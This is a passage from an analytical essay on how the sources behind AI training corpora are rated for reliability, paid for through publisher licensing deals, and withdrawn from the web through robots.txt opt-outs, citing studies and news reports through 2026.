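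Wikipedia's volunteers keep a public list of "perennial sources", whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. An editor who was not involved in a discussion may close it after judging the arguments by site policy, and the list records the outcome, from "generally reliable" down to "deprecated" and "blacklisted". The list comes closer to the definition than the commercial scores do, because it can rate an outlet separately by subject. Fox News has separate entries for its coverage of politics and science, its other news and its talk shows. But the editors who take part are self-selected, and they usually argue from examples rather than from a sample of an outlet's claims.

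Language models can also rate sources quickly and cheaply. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) found that three models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rates unreliable. Among sites NewsGuard rates reliable, all three models marked right-leaning ones as unreliable substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones.

A model may only be repeating an outlet's reputation. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, gave GPT-4 only the web addresses of 5,877 sites and asked for each site's political leaning. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.89 with MBFC's labels, although it declined to classify about two-thirds of the sites. An earlier study they cite, which tested credibility against a different set of ratings, found a correlation of only 0.54. GPT-4 had no articles to read, so it must have relied on what it had learned in training,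 possibly from MBFC's own pages among other sources. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, accordingly treats a match with MBFC as agreement with one professional standard, which it describes as contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

### How far raters agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings. Two came from NewsGuard and MBFC, a third from Ad Fontes Media, which has analysts from the left, right and centre rate each article, and a fourth from a panel of eight professional fact-checkers. The other two were a collection of lists merged by researchers and the Iffy index of unreliable sites. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, and a single underlying score accounted for 68% of the variation after a statistical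 procedure filled in the missing ratings.

Lin and colleagues conclude that experts largely agree on which sites are better than which. That seems right for the extremes, as the raters in the study all put Reuters above Natural News, a site known for health hoaxes. The sites in between are more open to dispute. On a scale from 0 to 1, MBFC gave the progressive site Common Dreams 0.75, while the fact-checkers gave it 0.03. NewsGuard gave the *Chicago Tribune* 0.92, and the fact-checkers gave it 0.58.

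Agreement on how sites rank also doesn't determine what score to use as a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.60 would exclude 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those Ad Fontes rated, partly because the fact-checkers had mostly looked at bad sites. A developer who applies one rater's cut-off to another's scores could end up with a very different corpus.

Whether agreement is evidence of truth depends on how the raters reached it. Suppose each of two raters approves 90% of reliable outlets and 30% of unreliable ones, and that half of all outlets are reliable. One approval triples the odds that an outlet is reliable, from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. If the second rater makes errors independently, a second approval triples the odds again, to 9:1, or 90%. If the second rater copies the first, the odds stay at 3:1. In general,

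posterior odds = prior odds × P(*A*₁ | reliable) / P(*A*₁ | unreliable) × P(*A*₂ | *A*₁, reliable) / P(*A*₂ | *A*₁, unreliable)

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two approvals. Copying makes the last fraction equal to 1. Goldman made the same point in 2001 about a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says: their number adds nothing.

The six sets are not fully independent. The Iffy index consists of sites that MBFC rated low in credibility. Raters who never see each other's work may still share training and habits, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias common to all six sets would carry over into the combined score. They also point out that a site's rating applies equally to everything on it, although poor sites often republish accurate stories from news agencies.

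So the agreement is decent evidence that raters are detecting a real difference in journalistic practice. It is weaker evidence of how often an outlet's claims are true, and weaker still for claims on a particular subject. To measure accuracy on a subject, researchers would have to draw a random sample of the outlet's claims about it and have people check them without knowing their source. Researchers use site ratings because that would be slow and expensive.

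### The dispute over NewsGuard

Ratings also affect sites' revenue, because advertising agencies can use them to keep advertisements off low-rated sites. American conservatives have long accused NewsGuard of marking down right-wing outlets. InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, notes a slightly different charge, that NewsGuard favours traditional newspapers. NewsGuard denies both. Its criteria give some support to the second charge, because a one-person site may lack the bylines, corrections column and separate opinion section that an established newsroom already has.

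The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* describes NewsGuard's conflict with the US government. In November 2024 Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, who went on to chair the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts, possibly in breach of antitrust law. In May 2025 the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's methods, communications and ratings going back to 2018. In September it allowed two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on terms that in effect barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard.

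NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for constitutionally protected journalism. Its complaint quotes Ferguson on using the commission's "tremendous array of investigative tools" against online publishers (NewsGuard, 2026). The FTC replied that NewsGuard had mischaracterised those remarks and could not show that an antitrust investigation into collusion over advertising was retaliation (Foretek, 2026, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*).

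The FTC dropped its demand for records in April, after settling with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars the companies from steering advertisers' money according to views about the truth of news reporting or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless an advertiser explicitly asks, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports. NewsGuard said this made its position worse. A federal judge still refused a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that, at the appeal hearing, judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the FTC had caused.

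The courts are deciding whether the government abused its powers, and a ruling for either side would not settle whether the ratings are fair. NewsGuard points out that left-wing sites have complained too, and that a court dismissed a defamation suit by one of them, Consortium News. Complaints from both sides do not prove that the ratings are balanced. A lower average score for conservative sites does not prove bias either, because outlets on one side could make more false claims. The comparison with language models is mildly reassuring for NewsGuard's conservative critics, because NewsGuard rated right-leaning sites more favorably than the models did. Only a blind check of sampled claims would show whose ratings were more accurate.

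### A rival encyclopedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025, presenting it as a more truthful alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers captured by left-wing editors. xAI's language model Grok writes and checks the articles, and accepts or rejects changes that readers suggest. Wikipedia relies on sources that its editors have approved through public argument, while xAI asks readers to trust a model's assessment of the evidence.

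Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* (2025). Much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia, but its articles cited far more sources that Wikipedia's editors had rated generally unreliable or blacklisted, including the conspiracy site Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront.

This is a good reason for caution, but it does not quite settle which encyclopedia is more reliable. The comparison relies on Wikipedia's own source list, which is part of what Musk disputes, although academic ratings supported the same conclusion. Citing a bad source is also different from making a false claim, since an article about a conspiracy theory may have to cite the people who spread it. A fair test would check statements on which the two encyclopedias contradict each other. Shared statements are less useful, because a Grokipedia sentence copied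 from Wikipedia cannot confirm the original.

### When control stands in for reliability

Some lists classify outlets by who controls them. State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media, places each media company on one of seven levels based on its funding, ownership and governance, and editorial control. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses the database to label articles in web corpora, merging the top three levels into "controlled" and the other four into "independent".

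In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which includes Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year from 2013, so 58% of the American state-media pages in their English data count as controlled, while none would under the 2024 labels. A Voice of America report from 2015 therefore moves from independent to controlled, although its text and the truth of its claims have not changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that applying labels to earlier years has limitations.

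For a report published after the change, the new label gives a reason to expect omissions on subjects the government cares about. But readers can infer little from it about how often the outlet is wrong. Al Jazeera, China's Xinhua and Voice of America are now all classified at the most controlled level, yet few editors would treat them as interchangeable on every subject. NewsGuard connects control to truth more directly, because a government-owned outlet can fail its test for false content by quoting its owner's false claims accurately but uncritically, especially if it has no effective charter guaranteeing its independence.

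### Removing Russian text by topic

Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues went further and removed text by language and topic when they built TildeOpen, a Latvian model for 34 European languages (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). They first blocked websites on public and custom blacklists, including outlets under EU sanctions, which they believe they are legally required to block. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

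Bergmanis and colleagues base their argument on how the text was produced. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison and the law also suppresses dissent on LGBT rights. Agreement among pages written under such laws doesn't show that their writers reached the same view independently, and a model trained on those pages would learn the state's position as if it were the common view. The researchers also cite the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence language models more than human readers.

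On questions about the war, the definition of reliability supports Bergmanis and colleagues. Russia's 2022 law punishes some true claims, so the claims that are still published are likely to be wrong in the same direction. But the filter removes texts for using the vocabulary of war, whatever they claim, so it drops both a state broadcaster's account of an attack and an exiled newspaper's account of the same attack. It can also delete Russian-language criticism of the war from Riga or Kyiv, and histories written long before the law. Such texts could have corrected the propaganda in Russian. Bergmanis and colleagues concede that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums.

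TildeOpen's developers defend singling out Russian by saying that the other languages in the corpus come from places where people can and do express a range of views. It is harder to say this of every one of those languages. In the multilingual data that Li and colleagues labelled, controlled outlets produced all the state-media pages from Hungary and Serbia and 93.5% of those from Turkey, and TildeOpen supports the main language of each country. Russian may still deserve stricter treatment, since controlling a broadcaster is much less drastic than imprisoning people for dissent, and independent outlets publish in all three languages. But the difference is one of degree, and the developers do not say how much suppression justifies a topic filter.

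There is also no measurement of what the filter achieved. Bergmanis and colleagues lacked the resources to train a second model without it, and they ran no formal test for political bias. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. A narrower filter could keep exiled newspapers and drop state outlets that cover the same topics, but someone would first have to rate the Russian-language sources one by one.

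## Licence: which publishers are paid, and for what

Rating sources one by one is slow, and many developers instead pay particular publishers for their text. They often cite reliability as a reason. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), which announced a deal with the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, describes the goal as helping people make "informed choices based on reliable information and news sources". But a contract only sets who may use which text and on what terms, so whether these deals favour reliable sources depends on how developers decide which publishers to offer them to.

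### What a deal grants

Most of the contracts are confidential, so outsiders piece together their terms from announcements, leaks and lists such as the one by Press Gazette, a British trade publication, updated in late May 2026.

A publisher can sell training and display licences separately or together, and *Le Monde* has done both. Its 2024 contract lets OpenAI train on its articles and show summaries of them in ChatGPT. Its 2025 contract lets Perplexity, an AI search company, write answers from its articles, with links, but not train on them.

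A contract can also cover an archive, a live feed or both. In 2023 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, let OpenAI train on its archive going back to 1985. Google's January 2025 deal was for a feed of current AP reporting for Gemini, according to *Google signs deal with AP to deliver up-to-date news* (O'Brien, 2025). MediaPost reports that OpenAI has since licensed the AP's vote counts through the 2028 US election season. A model trained on the archive might learn how agency reporters write about elections, but it would need a feed or vote counts to report who won last night.

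The licences whose lengths are publicly known run for two to five years. When a display licence ends, the developer can stop fetching the articles, but the end of a training licence doesn't change the model's weights. Two years of permission can therefore have a much longer effect, unless the contract requires the developer to retire the model. Exclusive deals seem to be rare. The business publisher Informa called its agreement with Microsoft non-exclusive, and the AP has sold licences to OpenAI, Google and Apple.

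Payment takes several forms. An executive at People Inc., an American magazine group, described its agreement with Meta as a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal" (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Amazon pays the British newspaper group Reach according to use. Some publishers also get technology or help with their own products. OpenAI, for example, helped Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) with its advertising software.

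The table shows what is publicly known about the permissions in nine deals.

| Deal | Training | Display in answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP and OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Not stated |
| Axel Springer and OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| *Le Monde* and OpenAI, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| *Financial Times* and OpenAI, 2024 | Unknown | Probably |
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Unknown | Yes |
| *Le Monde* and Perplexity, 2025 | No | Yes |
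| *New York Times* and Amazon, 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | Unknown | Yes |
| Apple and more than 20 publishers, 2026 | Unknown | Yes |

For example, Axel Springer, the German owner of *Bild*, *Welt*, Politico and Business Insider, licenses its articles to OpenAI. The licence lets ChatGPT summarise them, including those behind a paywall, with credit and a link, and OpenAI can also train on them.

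The purpose of the *Financial Times* deal is less clear. The deal covers current articles and the archive, from which Press Gazette infers that OpenAI will probably use the text for training as well as to answer live questions. That is a reasonable guess, but access to the archive doesn't prove that OpenAI trains on it, because software can also retrieve old articles to answer questions.

News Corp's deal with OpenAI gives permission to display articles and "to enhance its products". The second phrase is broad enough to include training, and Press Gazette takes the deal to cover use in OpenAI's language models. The *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, valued the deal at more than $250 million over five years. News Corp's deal with Meta, signed in March 2026, is worth up to $50 million a year for at least three years. It lets Meta's AI tools use the archives of News Corp's American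 and British titles and retrieve new articles, wording that could also include training. Trade reporters differ about Meta's earlier deals. Davies describes them as bringing publishers' content into Llama, Meta's language model, while Press Gazette describes them as supplying real-time content for Meta's assistant.

These gaps make it even harder to trace a model's habits to particular publishers. A newspaper could still have influenced a model even if its contract excluded training, because developers have also trained on text they did not pay for and defended this in court as fair use, an American exception to copyright.

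### Who has signed

OpenAI has the most individual deals. Besides the publishers already mentioned, it has agreements with the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post*, *The Atlantic*, *Time*, Vox Media, Condé Nast, Hearst, Axios, Spain's Prisa and the Nordic group Schibsted. In November 2026 it added the French daily *Le Figaro*. ChatGPT will show summaries and excerpts of the paper's current and archived articles, with links.

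Meta signed its first licensing deal with the news agency Reuters in 2024, then signed a group of publishers in December 2025, including CNN, Fox News, USA Today and *Le Monde*. The latest is reportedly Condé Nast, which publishes *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*. Two unnamed people told Davies that Roger Lynch, then Condé Nast's chief executive, disclosed the deal at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people.

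Apple joined the market on 30 November 2026 with deals for Siri AI, the new version of its assistant. The deals cover past and real-time reporting, and answers link to the articles behind them. Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* notes that the sums are undisclosed. Apple named 21 partners and said there were many more. Of those named, twelve are American, three British and three Canadian, with one each from Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. Only South Korea's *The Chosun Daily* comes from a country where English is not a main language. Siri AI does not yet run on iPhones in the EU, which may be why Apple named no French or German newspaper.

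Of the large developers, Anthropic resisted licensing publishers' text the longest. In August 2026 media executives said that it considered its use of that text fair use and had no plans for licences. In October it announced that Claude would show live results of the November midterm elections, according to *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026), a report by The News International. The trade magazine Adweek then reported that, just before the vote, Anthropic had signed a deal with the AP, its first with a digital news publisher.

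Adweek's report, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026), relies on two unnamed people. Anthropic did not respond to Adweek's questions and the AP did not comment on the record, but Claude did credit the AP in its answers on election night. The report covers polling data for that night and does not mention the AP's archive, so it gives no reason to think Anthropic can train on AP stories. Anthropic had already reported commercial licences in its public training summary for Claude Opus 5, without naming a licensor, so it has presumably paid for other kinds of text.

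Google's programme extends furthest beyond Europe and North America. Its pilot, announced in December 2025, includes *Folha* in Brazil, Infobae in Argentina, *Kompas* in Indonesia and *The Times of India*. Press Gazette notes that these are not licensing deals in the usual sense, though they are believed to involve cash and wider display rights. In a January 2025 court filing, several Indian publishers had complained that OpenAI had partners abroad but none in India. Press Gazette's list includes no publisher based in Africa.

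An observer quoted by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, thought that OpenAI seemed to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, though this is a loose pattern at best because OpenAI has had several British partners since 2024. Where OpenAI has only one partner in a country, a model with live access to that newspaper will get the country's news with the newspaper's framing. In France, a second deal can add a different political viewpoint, because *Le Monde* leans to the left and *Le Figaro* to the right.

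One licensing deal can cover many titles. Hearst's deal with OpenAI covers more than 40 newspapers and 20 magazines, while News Corp's covers titles in the US, Britain and Australia. USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, has a deal with Perplexity that includes more than 200 local titles. If the newspaper that reported the contaminated tap water belongs to such a chain, its owner may already have licensed the report. A family-owned local competitor probably has no deal, even if its chemistry reporter is better.

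The large lists are politically mixed. Meta's partners include CNN as well as Fox News, the *Washington Examiner* and the *Daily Caller* on the American right. Apple's include Newsmax and the *Guardian*, and OpenAI's include the *Guardian* and News Corp's *New York Post*. But the smaller progressive outlets in Press Gazette's list appear mainly as plaintiffs. The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet all sued OpenAI in 2024, as did the non-profit publisher of *Mother Jones*. The left side of OpenAI's list therefore consists mostly of large, established outlets and doesn't cover the full range of the American left.

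### How publishers get a deal

An archive helps a publisher get a licensing deal if developers cannot easily get the text elsewhere. *Time* gave OpenAI access to 101 years of back issues. The British parenting forum Mumsnet offered OpenAI a licence for more than six billion words of discussion, but its founder, Justine Roberts, said OpenAI was "more interested in datasets that are not easily accessible online". Mumsnet's pages were open to any crawler, so OpenAI had little reason to pay for access. Mumsnet then began legal action over scraping of its site.

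The risk of a lawsuit can be that reason. The *New York Times* negotiated with OpenAI for nine months before suing OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, asking for damages and the destruction of models trained on its articles. A licence protects a developer against such a claim from the publisher that signed it. When the AP signed, a professor suggested that a licence is also a kind of insurance against claims from other publishers. If a court forced OpenAI to delete the *Times*'s text, OpenAI would still have the AP's.

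A publisher can license its work to one developer while suing another. Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) notes that the *Times* signed its first AI deal while its case against OpenAI was still running. Amazon reportedly pays it $20 million to $25 million a year. CNN licenses its work to Meta and Apple, but sued Perplexity in May 2026 after the two failed to agree on terms. The *Times* results that Ehsan covers include $4 million in AI litigation costs. Most local newspapers couldn't spend that much, so a threat to sue is much more effective when it comes from a large publisher.

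Freshness and brand matter most for display. A developer that wants to answer questions about last night's election needs a supplier with reporters or vote counters already in place, and a familiar name under the answer may reassure users. The developer's own products matter too. Meta has been adding shopping features to its assistant, Muse, and the consultant David Buttle told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could support them.

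These criteria are somewhat related to reliability. A large newsroom is more likely to employ specialist reporters and lawyers, and the AP's vote count is a strong example because anyone can later compare it with the certified result. For that kind of question, a developer can pay for up-to-date information and also get a source with a good track record.

But the connection between payment and reliability is weak elsewhere. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay around $60 million a year to train on posts from Reddit, an online forum. That is more than the maximum Meta will pay News Corp in a year, although anyone can post on Reddit and no editor checks the claims. Reddit's enormous stock of informal conversation on almost any subject is valuable for reasons other than accuracy. News Corp's contract with OpenAI covers both the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Sun*, a British tabloid, but their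 common owner is no evidence that they are equally accurate. The best source on a town's tap water may be a reporter who has attended every council meeting for ten years, but none of the usual criteria would lead a developer to that reporter's newspaper.

Companies could also choose publishers for political balance. Apple calls its partners "a broad range of news publishers" and mentions timely, accurate answers, but its announcement gives no criteria for choosing them. A list that runs from Newsmax to the *Guardian* could come from seeking balance, or from signing famous brands and hoping to avoid complaints from either party. Meta said it wanted more global news, entertainment and lifestyle content, which is a range of subjects rather than political views.

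### Marketplaces and the publishers outside them

Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) divides the market into three tiers. The top tier is individual deals between large developers and well-known publishers, typically those most capable of suing. The second is intermediaries, which offer marketplaces, block unwanted crawlers or work out who contributed to an answer. The third is the remaining publishers, including local newspapers, indigenous media and many that publish in languages other than English, which are "effectively absent" from the market. That description fits independent local newspapers but is slightly too strong for local newspapers as a whole, since the big chains have brought hundreds of them into deals.

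Even the top tier has not protected publishers' traffic. Publishers with deals at first got noticeably more clicks from AI services than those without. Brookings reports that this advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025, as click-through rates from AI services fell to about a sixth of their earlier level.

Marketplaces could in principle include any publisher. Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace pays publishers for each use, and its first buyer is Microsoft's own Copilot assistant. But according to the Columbia Journalism Review, its launch partners were the AP, USA Today Co. and People Inc., all of which already had individual deals elsewhere. The AP's chief revenue officer, Kristin Heitmann, told Digiday that the project was in "very early days and experimental", and that the AP wanted to be involved partly on behalf of its customers, many of which are smaller news outlets.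 Perplexity has set up a $42.5 million pool, which it divides among publishers according to how often people or its software use their articles.

ProRata, a start-up with its own AI search engine, had signed more than 500 publications by June 2025. It estimates how much each source contributed to an answer and passes on half of the revenue. If *V* is the revenue from one answer and *w* is the newspaper's share of the contribution, the newspaper gets

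payment = 0.5 × *w* × *V*

Suppose an answer about the town's water earns two cents, half of which goes to publishers, and the local newspaper supplied a quarter of the answer. The newspaper then gets a quarter of a cent. Ten thousand such answers a year would bring in $25, and covering a reporter's $50,000 salary would take 20 million. These figures are hypothetical, but payment by use favours publishers whose subjects interest millions of people. A story that matters a great deal to 9,000 residents will earn very little, however accurate it is.

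Small publishers can also try to bargain together. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade association with about 2,200 members, has arranged licences with ProRata and the image-generation company Bria that each member can choose to join. Danish publishers negotiated through a single body, DPCMO. According to DPCMO, OpenAI declined to enter meaningful negotiations and then refused to talk to a mediator appointed by the Danish government. DPCMO took OpenAI to court in February 2026.

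Collective bargaining depends on large publishers staying in the group, and they can often do better alone. IAC, the parent company of Dotdash Meredith, tried to form a bargaining coalition. The effort collapsed "due to conflicting business incentives within the industry", according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and Dotdash Meredith signed its own contract with OpenAI.

The Brookings commentary therefore favours a statutory licence, which would let developers use publishers' work at rates set by a regulator, though publishers could opt out and make their own deals. It cites a European Parliament study that warns of biased and incomplete datasets if licensing stays voluntary. A statutory licence would pay the independent newspaper even if it had no lawyers or famous name. But it would also pay unreliable publishers unless somebody set an entry test, and whoever set it would face the same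 disputes as NewsGuard.

### Payment and dependence

Publishers argue that reporting costs money and that AI answers reduce the traffic that used to pay for it. Associated Press' *AP news is now available through Siri AI* quotes Heitmann, who called for commercial models that "protect intellectual property and provide fair compensation" when the AP joined Apple's programme. Reach's chief executive, Piers North, told staff that AI models quickly lose their value without publishers' reporting. If North is right, it is in developers' own interest to pay, though each would still prefer that a competitor paid instead.

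The most direct example of a deal that paid for journalism is Axios, which used OpenAI's money to open local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. How other publishers use the money is less clear. Schibsted said its OpenAI deal would bring extra resources for innovation and AI development, and Condé Nast's Lynch said the company's deal would begin to replace revenue lost as search traffic declined, but neither promise guarantees more reporters.

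The payments are large but make up a small share of the biggest publishers' revenue. If OpenAI and Meta each pay News Corp around $50 million a year, the two deals together bring in about $25 million a quarter, or roughly 1% of the $2.28 billion in quarterly revenue that News Corp reported in November 2026. Their share of profit would be higher, because licensing existing articles costs little.

Even a smaller share of income can make a publisher dependent if its other income is falling. The Brookings commentary describes a "double bind" in which AI products draw readers away from publishers, publishers turn to licensing to make up the loss, and much of that licensing runs through the same technology companies. A publisher in this position may find it hard to refuse poor terms at renewal.

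Critics also worry that newspapers will go easier on companies that pay them. An editor might do so without being asked, knowing that the paper's contract with OpenAI expires in the same month that a critical investigation is due. A reporter in one of the newsrooms that OpenAI helped Axios open could have to cover a dispute over a new data centre. Semafor, an American news site, took "substantial" sponsorship from Microsoft for an AI-assisted news feed, which raises the same concern without a licence.

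The deals alone are weak evidence that coverage has changed. News organisations usually separate their commercial and editorial staff, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the value of its own parent company's contracts. A newspaper seeking damages from OpenAI also has a financial interest, and might be tempted to cover the company more harshly. A fair test would track each outlet's coverage of a developer before and after the two signed a deal, and compare it with how outlets that had neither signed nor sued covered the same events. It would have to measure the tone of published stories and also count those that editors dropped or never assigned, which would be much harder to find.

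## Withdrawal: which publishers leave the open web corpora

Any publisher, with or without a licensing deal, can use robots.txt to bar AI crawlers. If accurate publishers do this more often than inaccurate ones, an unintended selection effect makes the remaining open text less reliable overall, even though the remaining pages haven't changed.

Suppose an open corpus contains 1,000 pages about tap water. Reputable sites published 800 of them, and 95% of those are accurate. Other sites published the remaining 200, and 60% of those are accurate. The reputable sites then withdraw 60% of their pages, and the other sites withdraw 9% of theirs.

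| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pages from reputable sites | 800 | 320 |
| Pages from other sites | 200 | 182 |
| Accurate pages | 880 | 413 |
| Inaccurate pages | 120 | 89 |
| Share accurate | 88% | 82% |

The corpus now has fewer inaccurate pages, but it has lost more than half of its accurate ones. In general, if reputable sites withdraw a share *a* of their pages and other sites withdraw a share *b*, then

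new odds = old odds × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*)

where the odds compare reputable pages with other pages. Here they fall from 4:1 to about 1.8:1. If both groups withdrew the same share, the odds would not change.

A developer could restore the 4:1 ratio by including each remaining reputable page 2.3 times on average, or get a 95% accurate corpus by dropping the other sites. Neither would bring back the 480 reputable pages that publishers withdrew. In Goldman's terms, the second corpus would be reliable but have less power, because it would contain answers to fewer of the questions people ask.

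### Opt-outs by reliability

The two withdrawal rates in the example come from *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026), though the paper counted sites rather than pages. It used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings to form two groups. The 3,369 reputable sites had high marks for factual reporting and credibility, and labels no further from the centre than "Left-Center" or "Right-Center". The 710 misinformation sites had low marks for both, and a label of "Questionable Source" or "Conspiracy-Pseudoscience". The comparison leaves out sites that fit neither group, including accurate outlets with strong political views.

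The researchers then looked for 63 AI crawlers in each site's robots.txt. Among sites with a usable file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites listed 15.5 AI crawlers on average and misinformation sites 0.77. About a quarter of the working misinformation sites had no usable file, so among all working sites, the shares that completely blocked at least one crawler are roughly 58% and 7%.

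CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, is the most important crawler for open corpora. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also examined six sets of old robots.txt files saved by the Internet Archive. The table shows the percentage of sites that barred CCBot and OpenAI's GPTBot.

| Snapshot | GPTBot, reputable | GPTBot, misinformation | CCBot, reputable | CCBot, misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
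| September 2023 | 16.3 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| January 2024 | 45.1 | 2.2 | 32.8 | 1.2 |
| May 2024 | 52.8 | 1.9 | 40.6 | 0.8 |
| September 2024 | 52.4 | 2.8 | 42.9 | 1.1 |
| January 2025 | 52.0 | 3.4 | 47.9 | 2.8 |
| May 2025 | 52.5 | 4.8 | 48.3 | 3.1 |

Over the same period, the share of reputable sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% to nearly 60%, while the share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. The first snapshot came a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot. If the sites in the invented example blocked CCBot at the May 2025 rates, the odds would fall from 4:1 to about 2.1:1, a slightly smaller drop than the headline figures give.

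A site's server can also refuse to send pages to an AI crawler. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each homepage under the name ClaudeBot, and 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. Under the name Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both, only one also barred them in robots.txt, so some refusals may come from a hosting or security company's settings. Reputable and misinformation sites therefore differ widely in what they declare in robots.txt, but may differ less in what a crawler can fetch. The researchers did not run this test for CCBot.

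*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found much the same pattern among 3,668 news outlets. GPTBot was barred by 55.4% of outlets with high factual reporting, 8.4% of those with mixed reporting and 3.7% of those with low reporting. Both studies rely on Media Bias/Fact Check, so this one does not independently confirm that accurate outlets leave. Opt-outs also varied by political label, with 58.0% of neutral outlets barring GPTBot, 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

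Neither study explains why the groups differ. A newspaper that sells subscriptions or licences has revenue to protect, while people who run a site mainly to spread its claims may welcome the copying. Popularity does not seem to fully explain the difference, since Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found no limits on AI crawlers at ten of the 14 misinformation sites they could check among the web's 10,000 most popular sites.

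### What the file can enforce

A robots.txt file cannot stop a crawler. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) describes it as not legally enforceable but respected by all the major search engines. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that bots were less likely to obey stricter instructions. AI assistants and AI search crawlers obeyed fairly well, but individual bots varied widely. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all complied.

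The file has more legal weight in the EU. EU law lets anyone mine lawfully accessible text unless the rightholder has opted out "by machine-readable means" (Lawenda, 2026, *Who sets the consent signal?*). The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these opt-outs.

Publishers usually have to name each crawler they want to bar, and they miss some. Among sites that barred at least one of the organisations Longpre and colleagues tracked, 91.5% barred OpenAI and 83.4% barred Common Crawl, but only 52.2% barred Meta. Some sites barred "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic said it did not use, but did not bar ClaudeBot. Publishers also cannot easily allow research while refusing commercial training. When they bar Common Crawl to stop AI companies from getting their pages through its archive, they also keep new pages from academics, who have cited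 Common Crawl in more than 10,000 articles.

Many site owners never decide for themselves whether to opt out of AI training. Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites in five countries in October 2026 and found that the share with an opt-out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Shoptet, a company that runs online shops, had recently added an instruction against AI training to its template as a default setting, which produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs. When a company opted its customers out by default, 60% to 95% of their sites carried the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on.

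Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, which rarely includes a site that bars its crawler. The opt-out rate was 2.94% on the Slovak list, but 4.30% in a random sample from Slovakia's official register of web addresses. Counts based on Common Crawl will therefore miss many of the sites that have left.

### How much text is leaving

Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three open corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of all tokens from sites that completely barred at least one AI organisation or web archive rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%. In the domains that supplied the most text, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. Among the news sites in that group, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

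These figures overstate the loss to any single developer, because a site counts as restricted even if it bars only one crawler. In the largest sources of C4, for example, sites barring OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, while sites barring Common Crawl held 13.3%. But the figures understate publishers' objections. Sites that supplied 45% of C4 restrict crawling in their terms of service, which most crawlers do not read.

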